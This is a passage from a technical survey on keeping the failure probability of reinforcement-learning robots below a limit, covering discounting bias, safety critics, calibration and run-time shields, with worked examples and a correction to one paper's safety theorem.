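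The usual surrogate for a limit on failure probability is a limit on the expected cumulative number of violations. It gives feedback at every step, so standard algorithms can use learned predictions of future cost to reduce noise. But those predictions introduce bias, and the surrogate is stricter than the original limit.

Chen and Paternain proposed a compromise in which the program scores windows of $w$ consecutive states. A window counts as safe only if all its states are in $K$. A run is safe exactly when all its windows are, so Boole's inequality again implies that the failure probability is at most $\delta$ if the expected number of unsafe windows is at most $\delta$. With $w = 1$ this is the cumulative surrogate, and with one window for the whole run it is the survival probability itself. Between these extremes, larger windows aren't always closer to the real constraint, although Chen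 and Paternain describe them that way. In a run of ten states where only the fifth is a violation, one window is unsafe if $w$ is 1 or 10, but five are unsafe if $w$ is 5.

Their algorithm largely avoids this problem because it uses the windows only to reward the policy, and adjusts the price $\lambda$ according to whole episodes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(b_N - (1-\delta))\},$$

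where $\eta$ is a step size. With $\delta = 0.05$, a safe episode lowers the price by $0.05\eta$ and a failed one raises it by $0.95\eta$. The price therefore settles only when about 5% of episodes fail. In six simulated tasks with a ball or a car, Chen and Paternain found a better trade-off between reward and safety than with either extreme.

### Late failures and the discount factor

Most learning algorithms discount future costs, which weakens the guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at the last of 500 steps has about 1/150 the weight of one at the first step. A policy that fails late can therefore appear to satisfy the constraint.

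Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much this matters. For an episode of $n$ steps, they charge $1 - \delta/n$ for each step outside $K$ and $-\delta/n$ for each step inside, and require the expected discounted sum to be at most 0. The failure probability is then at most

$$\delta \cdot m(\gamma), \qquad m(\gamma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^{-k}.$$

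Without discounting, $m$ is 1 and the bound is $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 500 steps, $m$ is about 30, so a limit of 0.1 guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 3, which is true of any probability. The designer can restore the guarantee by replacing $\delta$ in the charges with $\delta/m(\gamma)$, but this would tighten the limit from 0.1 to about 0.003. Using a discount factor closer to 1 is a milder remedy, since $m$ is only about 1.03 when $\gamma = 0.9999$.

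### Limiting violations during training

Adjusting a price also allows many violations before it settles, which is a serious drawback if the robot trains in the real world. Mestres and colleagues use a method called robust safe gradient flow, which tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. Let $G(\theta)$ be the amount by which the policy exceeds the constraint, so that $G \le 0$ means it complies. At each update, the program chooses the change of direction $\xi$ closest to the one that would raise the reward fastest, among those that satisfy

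$$\alpha\, G(\theta) + \nabla G(\theta) \cdot \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0.$$

The middle term is the predicted rate of change of $G$. When the policy is well within the limit, $G$ is negative and may rise a little, but it has to fall if the policy exceeds the limit. A control barrier function works on the same principle, but it restricts the robot's movements instead of changes to the policy. The last term, with $\beta > 0$, discourages steps so large that the prediction becomes unreliable.

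The program can only estimate $G$ and its gradient. Let $e_G$ and $e_{\nabla}$ be bounds on the errors in these two estimates, including both sampling noise and bias. If the first policy complies, Mestres and colleagues prove that with high probability every later one satisfies

$$G(\theta) \;\le\; e_G + \frac{e_{\nabla}^2}{2\alpha(\beta - Lh)},$$

where $h$ is the largest step size and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of $G$ can change. More episodes per update reduce the sampling noise but not the bias. If the first policy does not comply, its excess shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\alpha h$ per update until it reaches about this level.

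They tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. All training took place in simulation, with ten-second episodes and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Task | Safe set | $\delta$ | Steps per episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, centre of pressure within the feet's support area | 0.1 | 500 | 520 million |
| Squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | 0.1 | 500 | 590 million |
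| Crawling | Body and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.1 | 500 | 790 million |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 0.05 | 1,000 | 790 million |

The experiments compared the new method with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm without a constraint. In walking, the new method had far fewer violations and eventually earned a similar reward. In squatting and crawling, it learned the movements while staying within the height limits, but the standard algorithm did not. In squatting, the new method was also safer than the Lagrangian version of the standard algorithm and earned about the same reward. A plain penalty for violations worked equally well, but only with the right weight, which is hard to know in advance. For the drone, larger penalties made the standard algorithm unstable.

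The trained policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that flew towards it. Mestres and colleagues plot the violation rates in simulation over five training runs but give no failure rate for the physical robots. The trials are good evidence that the method can train complex robots, but they do not establish that the failure probability was below 10% or 5%.

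The theory does not establish this either, because the trials break several of its assumptions. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that they used fewer episodes per update and larger steps than the proofs require, and that they could not tightly bound the bias of their estimates. In the crawling task, they also tightened the height limit during training. They trained on the cumulative surrogate because learning tended to stall when they used the survival probability itself. At their discount factor, the bound on the failure probability is about 3 for the humanoid and 115 for the drone, and a bound above 1 does not limit a probability.

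The training bound is just as loose with the chosen settings. For the humanoid, $\alpha$ was 0.00002 and $h$ was 0.5, so the bound guarantees that an initial excess shrinks by only 0.001% per update, or about 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting task. With such a small $\alpha$, an error of 0.01 in the gradient adds at least 2.5 discounted violations per episode to the bound. The program also estimated the constraint from segments of 24 or 32 steps, although an episode has 500 or 1,000 steps. The observed violation rates were much lower than these bounds, so a designer has to measure how often such a robot fails in separate test runs.

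## Estimating failure probability from data

A designer without a reliable model can still estimate the probability of a fall by running the robot many times and counting its falls. This works well for one fixed policy under fixed conditions. Estimating the risk of every action in every state requires methods that extract more information from each run, and these methods introduce their own errors.

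### Counting failures in test runs

Suppose the robot completes $n$ independent test episodes without a fall. If its true failure probability is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If there are no falls in 300 episodes, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 episodes without a fall. A single fall in 300 episodes raises the bound to about 1.6%.

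The formula assumes that the episodes do not share a cause of failure. Suppose one day in ten is wet and the robot always falls on wet days. If all 300 episodes take place on the same day, the robot has a 90% chance of passing the test, although its failure probability is 10%. The designer would have to spread the episodes over many days.

The bound also applies only to the policy, floor and mix of starting states that were tested, and it no longer holds if the designer retrains the policy. Testing several policies weakens it too. A policy that fails 1% of the time passes a 300-episode test with probability 0.049. If a designer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Testing each policy for about 600 episodes lowers this chance to 5%.

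A test gives only one estimate of the failure probability, averaged over the starting states. The two heated rooms had 6,348 safe states on a 0.1 °C grid, so estimating the probability separately for each state from 300 episodes would take about 1.9 million ten-hour episodes.

### Learning from one transition at a time

A safety critic is a learned estimate of the probability of future violation after taking an action in a state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained such a critic with the recursion for the failure probability $W$. The exact recursion averages over all possible next states, which requires the transition probabilities. The critic uses the one next state $s'$ that actually occurred, together with the action $a'$ that the policy takes there:

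$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is outside } K,\\ \gamma\, Q(s',a') & \text{if } s \text{ is in } K.\end{cases}$$

The program then moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards the target. Suppose the current estimates for slow movement are 0.20 at the edge and 0.10 when steady, there is no discounting, and each update covers a tenth of the distance. If the robot moves from the edge back to steady, the target is 0.10 and the estimate for the edge drops to 0.19. If the robot falls, the target is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.28. A single target is noisy, but the average target equals the right-hand side of the exact recursion. Every step therefore provides some information, even in episodes where the robot never falls.

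The choice of data matters because the critic estimates the risk of failure under the policy that produced the data. Early in training, a sensible action may precede a fall only because the policy's later actions were unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on recent episodes in which the policy already avoided actions with a high estimated risk. In simulation, a four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with this method and about three times as often with the same algorithm without the critic. Their safety proof assumes an exact critic, but they state that their experiments do not rely on this assumption. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains its critic on the same kind of target.

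### Updates without a discount factor

The factor $\gamma$ is there to make the updates converge. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every exact update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at least a fixed proportion, here 1%.

Without discounting or a deadline, this no longer holds. If two sets of estimates for the robot differ by 0.1 both in steady and at the edge, they still differ by 0.1 in steady after one update, because the robot cannot fall from there in a single step. If the robot can also wait, an update leaves any estimate for waiting unchanged, and the difference may never shrink.

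*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) shows that learning can still work without a discount factor if the agent cannot put off the end of a run forever. The expected time until the end then plays the role of the discount factor. For the robot without the option to wait, the longest expected time is 910 steps from steady and 810 from the edge. If we divide the error in each state by that state's expected time, the largest of these ratios shrinks by at least 1 part in 910 with every exact update. The program does not need to know these times.

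Chang and Bansal prove that a table of estimates converges with probability 1 to the highest probability of reaching a target, provided that every action is taken infinitely often in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The table is much smaller than a full model of the transition probabilities. For the two heated rooms with three commands, the table has about 19,000 estimates, while the model has about 121 million probabilities. On a standard set of benchmark problems, their method also needed far fewer samples than the best earlier method, which first estimates the transition probabilities.

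The condition rules out actions like "wait". A designer can merge the states in which an agent could stay forever into a single state, but must first know which transitions are possible. The theorem also does not bound the error after a finite number of runs. Chang and Bansal explain that the known bounds depend on quantities the learner cannot observe, such as the smallest transition probability.

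### From a table to a neural network

A convergence theorem for a table does not carry over to a trained network. Updating a network changes the estimates for many states at once, rather than a single number as in a table, so a fall at one corner of the platform may also change the estimated risk in the middle. Fitting the network can therefore increase errors that the update itself would have reduced.

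Good test results do not close this gap. For example, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) reports that a learned Hamilton–Jacobi function for a simple car agreed closely with a reference solution, but offers no guarantee that the fitting procedure converges. A designer therefore has to measure the error of a trained critic.

### The effect of discounting

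An exact discounted critic gives $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]$, where $\tau$ is the time of the first violation and a run without a violation counts as 0. This is the failure probability for a mission that ends at random, with probability $1-\gamma$ before each step, rather than after a fixed number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, such a mission lasts about 100 steps on average.

For a fixed horizon of $T$ steps, a violation at or before $T$ contributes at least $\gamma^T$ to the average, and therefore

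$$P(\tau \le T) \le \gamma^{-T}\, \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}].$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma^{-T}$ is 2.7 for 100 steps and 152 for 500 steps. The next table compares the exact discounted value with the true failure probability for the robot that starts steady.

| Policy | Discounted value | Failure within 100 steps | Failure within 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.42 |
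| Fast when steady, slow at the edge | 0.495 | 0.634 | 0.99 |
| Always fast | 0.765 | 0.970 | 1.00 |

The discounted value of 0.097 for "always slow" is close to the failure probability over 100 steps, but over 500 steps the robot falls in 42% of missions. A designer who compared 0.097 with a failure limit of 0.1 would therefore wrongly accept "always slow" for 500-step missions. Using the inequality avoids this mistake, but its bounds are loose, at 0.27 for 100 steps and 15 for 500 steps. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% over 500 steps would require a discounted value of at most 0.000066, far smaller than the likely error of a neural network.

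When the critic estimates success instead of failure, discounting makes the estimate conservative. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) proves that the discounted value is a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target safely. This bound can be far below the true probability. For example, a robot that always arrives safely after exactly 200 steps gets a value of 0.13 at $\gamma = 0.99$. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* corrects for this by dividing the value by an estimate of the average $\gamma^{T}$ over successful runs, where $T$ is now the arrival time. The division gives the correct probability of 1 in this example, but in general the result is an approximation and is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

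### Choosing between noisy estimates

A program that looks for the safest action introduces another error, which makes the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose two actions each lead to failure with probability 0.10, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.05. The lower of the two estimates is 0.15 if both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.05 otherwise. On average it is

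$$0.25 \times 0.15 + 0.75 \times 0.05 = 0.075.$$

Although each estimate is unbiased, the lower of the two is too low on average. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.05. If the critic's target uses this minimum, the error also spreads to earlier states.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that such errors matter more for costs than for rewards. Adding the same error to a reward critic's estimate for every action doesn't change which action looks best, but a cost critic that is too low by the same amount everywhere can make a policy that exceeds its limit appear to meet it.

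In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the error for expected discounted costs by comparing two standard algorithms' estimates during training with averages over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low in all the environments they show. Their remedy stores past unsafe states and adds a cost to states that resemble them. This considerably reduced violations during training, with rewards similar to those of other methods.

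Another remedy is to choose the action with one estimate and evaluate it with a second, independent one. In the example, the second estimate averages the correct 0.10. In practice the two are rarely independent. Gao and colleagues note that a policy represented by a separate network changes so slowly that the two estimates stay close and some of the bias remains.

The estimate can also include a safety margin. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the failure probability. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Don't Trade Off Safety* train several critics and use an upper estimate. For example, if the critics average 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.03, an upper estimate two standard deviations above the average is 0.14. The margin helps when the critics disagree, but critics trained on the same data can make the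 same errors.

In *EigenSafe*, by Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), a real robot arm poured almonds from a bowl into a pan. At each step, a program rated the safety of 50 candidate actions. The arm did better with the action rated tenth safest than with the one rated safest. Jang and colleagues explain that the top rating often goes to an action unlike those in the training data, and that ratings of such actions are unreliable. They tested each setting only 20 times. Even if all 20 runs were safe, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 14%.

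### Reachability estimation and what followed

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put a learned failure probability at the centre of policy training. Their method, RESPO, learns an estimate $p(s)$ of the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint from state $s$. It then minimises the average over starting states of

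$$(1-p(s))\,\big[-v(s) + \lambda\, C(s)\big] + p(s)\, C(s),$$

where $v$ is the expected reward, $C$ is the expected discounted cost of violations and $\lambda$ is a price. Where $p$ is close to 0, the policy pursues reward and pays the price for violations. Where $p$ is close to 1, it only tries to keep violations low.

For the robot on the platform, an exact $p$ with $\gamma = 0.99$ would be 0.097 in the steady state and 0.195 in the edge state, so the reward would keep most of its weight in both. Without discounting, over an infinite horizon, $p$ would be 1 in both states and the reward would drop out of the objective. The discount factor therefore changes the objective and also helps the updates converge.

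Ganai and colleagues prove that, in finite systems and under several assumptions, training converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy. One assumption is that the reward and cost critics learn fastest, followed by the policy, then $p$, then the Lagrange multiplier. In their experiments, rewards fell when $p$ learned faster or slower than this order requires. If $p$ learns too fast, it describes the current policy instead of the safest one.

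In simulated tasks with up to 76 observed variables, RESPO had the best overall balance of reward and violations. In one task, where a robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, another method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. These comparisons show that $p$ is useful for training, but they do not test whether 10% of runs fail from a state where $p$ is 0.10.

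EigenSafe drops the discount factor and instead learns the nearly constant factor by which each step eventually multiplies the survival probability:

$$V_T(s) \approx c\,\phi(s)\,\lambda^{T}.$$

Here $V_T(s)$ is the probability of surviving $T$ steps, $c$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ is now this factor, which describes the whole policy. The function $\phi$ compares states. For "always slow", $\phi$ at the edge is about 0.89 times its value in steady. The method learns $\lambda$ and $\phi$ from recorded transitions and can distinguish careful policies from reckless ones even when all of them eventually fail.

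Jang and colleagues found that their method balanced reward and safety better than RESPO in four simulated tasks. However, small errors in $\lambda$ compound over many steps. If the learned factor for "always slow" were 0.9979 instead of 0.9989, the predicted probability of surviving 500 steps would be about 0.35 instead of 0.58. Jang and colleagues warn that the method can overestimate safety early in training, before the policy has settled.

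### Exploring from a safe set

A cautious learner can also keep overestimating the failure probability. If it assumes that unfamiliar states are dangerous, it avoids them and never learns that some are safe. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, tried to solve this by expanding a probabilistic safe set from within.

The method starts with a policy and the states from which it fails with probability at most $\alpha$. It then calculates how much extra risk the next policy may take at each step. If the failure probability from a state is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a run lasts another 50 steps on average, the allowance is $(0.2-0.1)/50 = 0.002$ per step. The method uses the smallest allowance $\epsilon$ found in the safe set and forms the Lyapunov function

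$$L(s) = W(s) + \epsilon \times (\text{expected remaining steps}).$$

$L$ is at most $\alpha$ in every state of the safe set. The next policy must keep the expected value of $L$ from rising, where a violation counts as 1. By the same argument as for a barrier certificate, the next policy fails with probability at most $\alpha$ from every state in the old safe set, so the safe set never shrinks.

Within this limit, Huh and Yang use two policies. One takes the safest permitted actions and defines the safe set. The other takes the riskiest permitted actions, which lead the agent to the set's boundary and sometimes beyond it. If the agent returns safely often enough, the algorithm adds the states it visited to the set.

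They tested this with $\alpha = 0.2$ on a simulated point mass, using tables and 20 training runs. After 100 policy updates, each based on a million steps, the exploring method had identified 44% of the true safe set on average, compared with 34% for ordinary learning. On a simulated robot arm with neural networks, the exploring method wrongly labelled an average of 4.1% of all states as safe over ten training runs, compared with 7.3% without exploration.

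The guarantee requires exact values of $W$, and Huh and Yang acknowledge that it does not strictly hold with learned ones. Two of their choices also make the failure estimates more optimistic. They use a discount factor below 1, and in the neural network version the target uses the lower of two failure critics. They took the lower value to avoid overestimating failure, which makes sense for learning speed but is less cautious about safety.

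### Adding the equations of motion

Sometimes a designer knows the equations of motion but has too many state variables to compute the probability on a grid. For this case, Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, combine learning from runs with a differential equation that the true reach-avoid probability satisfies.

They add the remaining time to the state and freeze finished runs, as in the earlier conversion of reach-avoid problems to survival. With a reward of 1 for ending in the target, the expected reward is exactly the reach-avoid probability, so they can set $\gamma = 1$. Their target also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, but here the critics estimate success, so the lower value is cautious.

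Training starts with only simulated runs, then gradually adds penalties for violating the differential equation or having the wrong values at the boundary. The order matters because a network can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be wrong. For example, a function that is 0 over most of the state space has no slope there, so it satisfies the equation in that region.

Hoshino and Nakahira demonstrated this on a randomly moving point that had to reach a target within a time limit, a problem with a known solution. They trained each method ten times:

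| Method | Runs with a good policy | Accuracy of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs only | 10 | Lower |
| Equation only | 4 | High in the 4 successful runs |
| Simulated runs, then equation | 10 | High |

A comparison with simulated runs revealed the problem in the six failed runs. Their equation and boundary errors were small, so these errors alone would not have revealed it.

The second test was a drifting car with seven state variables plus the remaining time. Hoshino and Nakahira compared the learned probabilities with the success rates in repeated simulations of each trained policy. The mean squared error was 0.0586 for the combined method and 0.0657 for the same algorithm trained on runs alone. The typical errors were therefore about 0.24 and 0.26, so the improvement was small and both methods were far too inaccurate to check a failure limit of 1%. The combined method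 was more accurate than training on runs alone in states far from the car's usual paths, but less accurate close to them.

They also derive a bound on the error of the learned probability for the trained policy. The bound depends on how badly the network violates the equation and the boundary values, how steeply these errors can change between tested points, and a constant specific to the system. Without numbers for these quantities, the bound gives a reason why the extra penalties should help but does not certify a particular network.

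### Calibrating a critic

A critic is calibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of runs fail when it predicts 0.10. A designer can check this by grouping fresh test runs by predicted risk and counting the failures in each group. The sample sizes from the start of this section apply to each group separately. For example, to show that runs with a very low predicted risk fail at most 1% of the time, the designer needs about 300 independent runs in that group with no failures.

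Conformal prediction can help even if the critic's failure probabilities are wrong, as long as they tend to be higher for dangerous cases. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies it to a robot that might spill something. Suppose a designer has 99 recorded cases in which an action caused a spill, and the fifth-lowest failure probability predicted for them is 0.3. If the next spill comes from the same source as the recorded ones, the chance that its predicted failure probability is below 0.3 is at most 5%.

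Formally, the recorded cases and the new one have to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The 5% is also an average over possible sets of recorded cases. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) says the same of its own safety guarantee. With 99 recorded spills, about one set in ten would give a threshold that misses more than 8% of future spills.

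The guarantee depends on which type of recorded case is used to set the threshold. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses only successful runs to set a threshold for stopping a robot early, which limits how often the robot stops during a run that would have succeeded, but not how often it continues towards failure. The spill threshold limits missed failures but not false alarms. Neither threshold gives the failure probability of an accepted action, which also depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 2% of proposed actions cause a spill and the threshold misses 5% of those, about 0.1% of proposed actions are both accepted and harmful. If 40% cause a spill, the figure is 2%.

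*AnySafe* (2025) uses the same technique to set how close a robot may come to a failure state, and in its tests the calibrated robot kept the intended distance. But acting on a threshold changes the situations a robot meets, and so does retraining its policy. The old cases may then no longer resemble the new ones, and the designer has to record new runs under the changed policy to restore the guarantee.

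## Restricting actions during operation

A designer can train a policy carefully and still not know exactly how risky it is. Before each action reaches the machine, a run-time filter estimates how dangerous it is and replaces it if the danger is too great. The same filter can work with any policy, including one that is still learning.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, called such a filter a "shield". It can either give the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses, or correct the chosen action if it would break a rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that a filter can mask forbidden actions when there are only a few, and can project a continuous action, such as a steering angle, onto the permitted range.

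When chance plays a part, almost every action carries some risk, so the filter needs a threshold. A typical filter makes each decision in three steps:

1. The task policy, trained for reward, proposes an action.
2. The filter computes the probability of surviving the horizon if the machine takes this action once and follows the safest policy afterwards.
3. If this probability is high enough, the machine takes the action. Otherwise it takes the safest one.

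Suppose the robot's task policy always proposes moving fast, and the filter requires a three-step survival probability of at least 0.95. From steady, the robot survives a fast step followed by slow ones with probability $0.9 \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 0.89 \approx 0.988$, so the filter accepts the fast step. At the edge, moving fast gives 0.678 and moving slow gives 0.888. Both are below 0.95, so the robot takes the safest action and moves slow.

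### A horizon that restarts at every step

The filtered robot therefore moves fast when steady and slow at the edge. Its probability of surviving 100 steps is 0.366, even though every action the filter accepted had a survival probability of at least 0.95.

One reason is that each check covers only the next three steps, and the three-step count restarts at every decision. Even if the robot survived each stretch of three steps with probability 0.95, it would survive 33 such stretches in a row with probability $0.95^{33} \approx 0.18$. The other reason is that the check assumes the safest policy takes over after the proposed action, but the task policy then proposes another fast step, and the filter accepts that one too.

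A longer horizon does not solve the problem, because each fast step uses up some of the permitted risk and a fixed threshold ignores the risk already used. Suppose the designer wants a failure probability of at most 0.2 over 100 steps, and the filter requires a survival probability of at least 0.8 over the remaining steps. The first fast step passes with a survival probability of 0.888, and later ones pass more easily because fewer steps remain. At the edge, a fast step never passes. The robot therefore behaves exactly as before and survives with probability 0.366.

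The usual probabilistic shields block an action if it is riskier than the safest one by more than a set factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that these shields, which judge each state separately, guarantee nothing about the whole run.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) lengthen the check differently, by training a critic to estimate the probability that an entire option will finish safely, which is close to the option's $\kappa$. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a filter that checks single steps, and the agent performed the task equally well. But an agent can still accumulate risk over many options, just as the robot does over many steps.

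### Giving each next state its own allowance

The solution is to track a risk budget $q_t$, the failure probability still allowed for the rest of the run. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) makes this budget part of the state. The agent chooses an action and a risk budget $q'(s')$ for each possible next state $s'$.

Let $W_t^{*}(s)$ be the least achievable failure probability from state $s$ at time $t$. The budget starts at $q_0 = \delta$, which must be at least $W_0^{*}(s_0)$. Every choice must then satisfy two conditions:

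$$q'(s') \ge W_{t+1}^{*}(s') \;\text{ for every possible } s', \qquad \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\, q'(s') \le q_t.$$

The allowance for the state that occurs becomes the new budget $q_{t+1}$. Some choice always meets both conditions, because if the agent takes the safest action and gives each next state its least achievable failure probability, the average is $W_t^{*}(s_t)$, which is no larger than $q_t$.

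To prove that total failure is at most $\delta$, freeze each run at its first violation. Outside $K$ the least achievable failure probability is 1, so the budget of a failed run is 1 and stays there. The condition on the average means that, whatever has happened up to time $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[q_{t+1} \mid \text{history up to } t] \le q_t.$$

Averaging both sides over all histories gives $\mathbb{E}[q_{t+1}] \le \mathbb{E}[q_t]$. Applying this at every step from $N$ back to 0 gives $\mathbb{E}[q_N] \le q_0 = \delta$. The final budget is 1 on every failed run and at least 0 on every other run, so

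$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \mathbb{E}[q_N] \le \delta.$$

For the robot with $\delta = 0.2$ and 100 steps, "always slow" uses 0.103 of the budget, leaving 0.097. A fast step from steady raises the chance of reaching the edge by 0.09, and the failure probability is about 0.099 higher from the edge than from steady. Each fast step therefore adds about 0.009 to the failure probability, so the remaining budget allows roughly eleven of them.

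At the first step, the least achievable failure probabilities over the remaining 99 steps are 0.102 from steady and 0.201 from the edge. If the robot moves fast, they average 0.112, which leaves 0.088 of the 0.2 budget to distribute. If the edge gets only its minimum, steady can have $(0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.201)/0.9 \approx 0.2$, so a robot that stays steady keeps almost its whole budget and can move fast again. Once it slips to the edge, it must act as safely as possible for the rest of the run. Alternatively, the robot can spread the risk over a fixed number of steps.

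| Policy over 100 steps, from steady | Failure probability | Average fast steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.103 | 0 |
| Fast until the first slip, then always slow | 0.193 | 10.0 |
| Fast when steady for 12 steps, then always slow | 0.196 | 10.4 |
| Fast when steady for 13 steps, then always slow | 0.203 | 11.2 |
| Fast when steady, slow at the edge throughout | 0.634 | 57 |

### Risk in branches that never happen

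Heck and colleagues prove that a filter that only adds up the risk during a run, without getting allowances from the agent, cannot make every policy safe and also leave every safe policy unchanged. Their example limits the probability of failure to 0.5. A system enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. In the first room, the filter cannot distinguish these policies because it has no information about what the policy would have done in the second.

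Keeping a running total of risk fails in this example. One of the filters that Heck and colleagues study weights each added risk by the probability of reaching that point, and blocks risky actions once the total exceeds the limit. In either room the fatal action adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which is just within the limit, so the filter allows it in both. Allowances avoid the problem because the agent has to divide the budget before it knows which room it will enter. It can give one room an allowance of 1 only if it gives the other 0.

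Heck and colleagues also construct a filter that is safe without allowances from the agent. At first it permits only the safest actions. After each episode, it unblocks actions as long as the riskiest policy it would then permit still meets the limit. It does this only between episodes because unblocking actions during an episode could permit the fatal action in whichever room the system had just entered.

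This filter was tested on an agent trained only for reward. The table gives the failure probability and the share of actions that each filter allowed. The fixed threshold caps the extra risk of each action at a set amount.

| Task and failure limit | No filter | Safest actions only | Fixed threshold | Updated after each episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.047 / 84% |
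| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% |
| Larger drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% |

In the first two tasks, the fixed threshold blocked no actions and the agent exceeded the limit. In the third, it happened to work well and allowed more actions than the safe filter. A designer cannot tell in advance which will happen.

### Recovery-based shielding with RECREG

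*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler rule, in which the agent chooses only an action. The method enforces regular safety properties, which are requirements whose violation a finite automaton can detect from the events so far. In the video game Seaquest, for example, a submarine may have to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The method adds the automaton's state to the system's state, so a violation again means entering an unsafe state.

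RECREG trains a task policy for reward and a backup policy for safety. At step $t$, it accepts the task policy's action if the probability of failure is below a risk level $\epsilon_t$, assuming the backup policy takes over afterwards. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The risk levels must sum to at most $\epsilon$, the overall limit. For an episode of $T$ steps, each level can be $\epsilon/T$.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a critic can learn the failure probability over a finite horizon $H$:

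$$Q^{(i)}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{c(s'),\, Q^{(i+1)}(s', \pi_{\text{safe}}(s'))\}\big], \qquad Q^{(H)} = 0.$$

Here $c(s')$ is 1 if $s'$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the backup policy. $Q^{(0)}$ is the probability of failure within $H$ steps, and it needs no discount factor. The filter compares $Q^{(0)}$ with $\epsilon_t$, which is valid only if every action with a probability of at least $\epsilon_t$ of ever failing also has a probability of at least $\epsilon_t$ of failing within $H$ steps. This assumption is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop in time, but it is false for the robot with $H = 3$ and $\epsilon_t = 0.05$, since a fast step from steady has a three-step failure probability of 0.012 even though the robot is certain to fall eventually. In such cases, the problem of the restarted horizon returns.

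The main safety theorem states that the filtered policy fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, provided that the backup policy alone fails with probability below $\epsilon$ from every starting state and the levels add up to at most $\epsilon$. The theorem is wrong as stated, because the proof omits failures while the backup policy is in control before the first accepted action. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$ and there are two steps with levels of 0.05 each. On the first step, every action fails with probability 0.09, so the filter rejects them all and the backup policy acts. On the second step, a harmless action is available, but the task policy proposes one that fails with probability 0.04, and the filter accepts it. All the conditions hold, but the total failure probability is $0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.04 \approx 0.126$.

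The argument from the previous proof gives a correct bound. On average, a backup action leaves the backup policy's failure probability unchanged, and an accepted action raises it by at most $\epsilon_t$. The total failure probability is therefore at most the backup policy's initial failure probability plus the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. To keep the total at or below $\epsilon$, the designer has to subtract the initial failure probability from $\epsilon$ and divide the remainder among the $\epsilon_t$.

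Equal levels can also be very cautious. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 100 steps, each level is 0.002, but even moving slowly from steady has a failure probability of 0.103 at the start and about 0.05 halfway through. The robot is allowed to move fast only on the last step.

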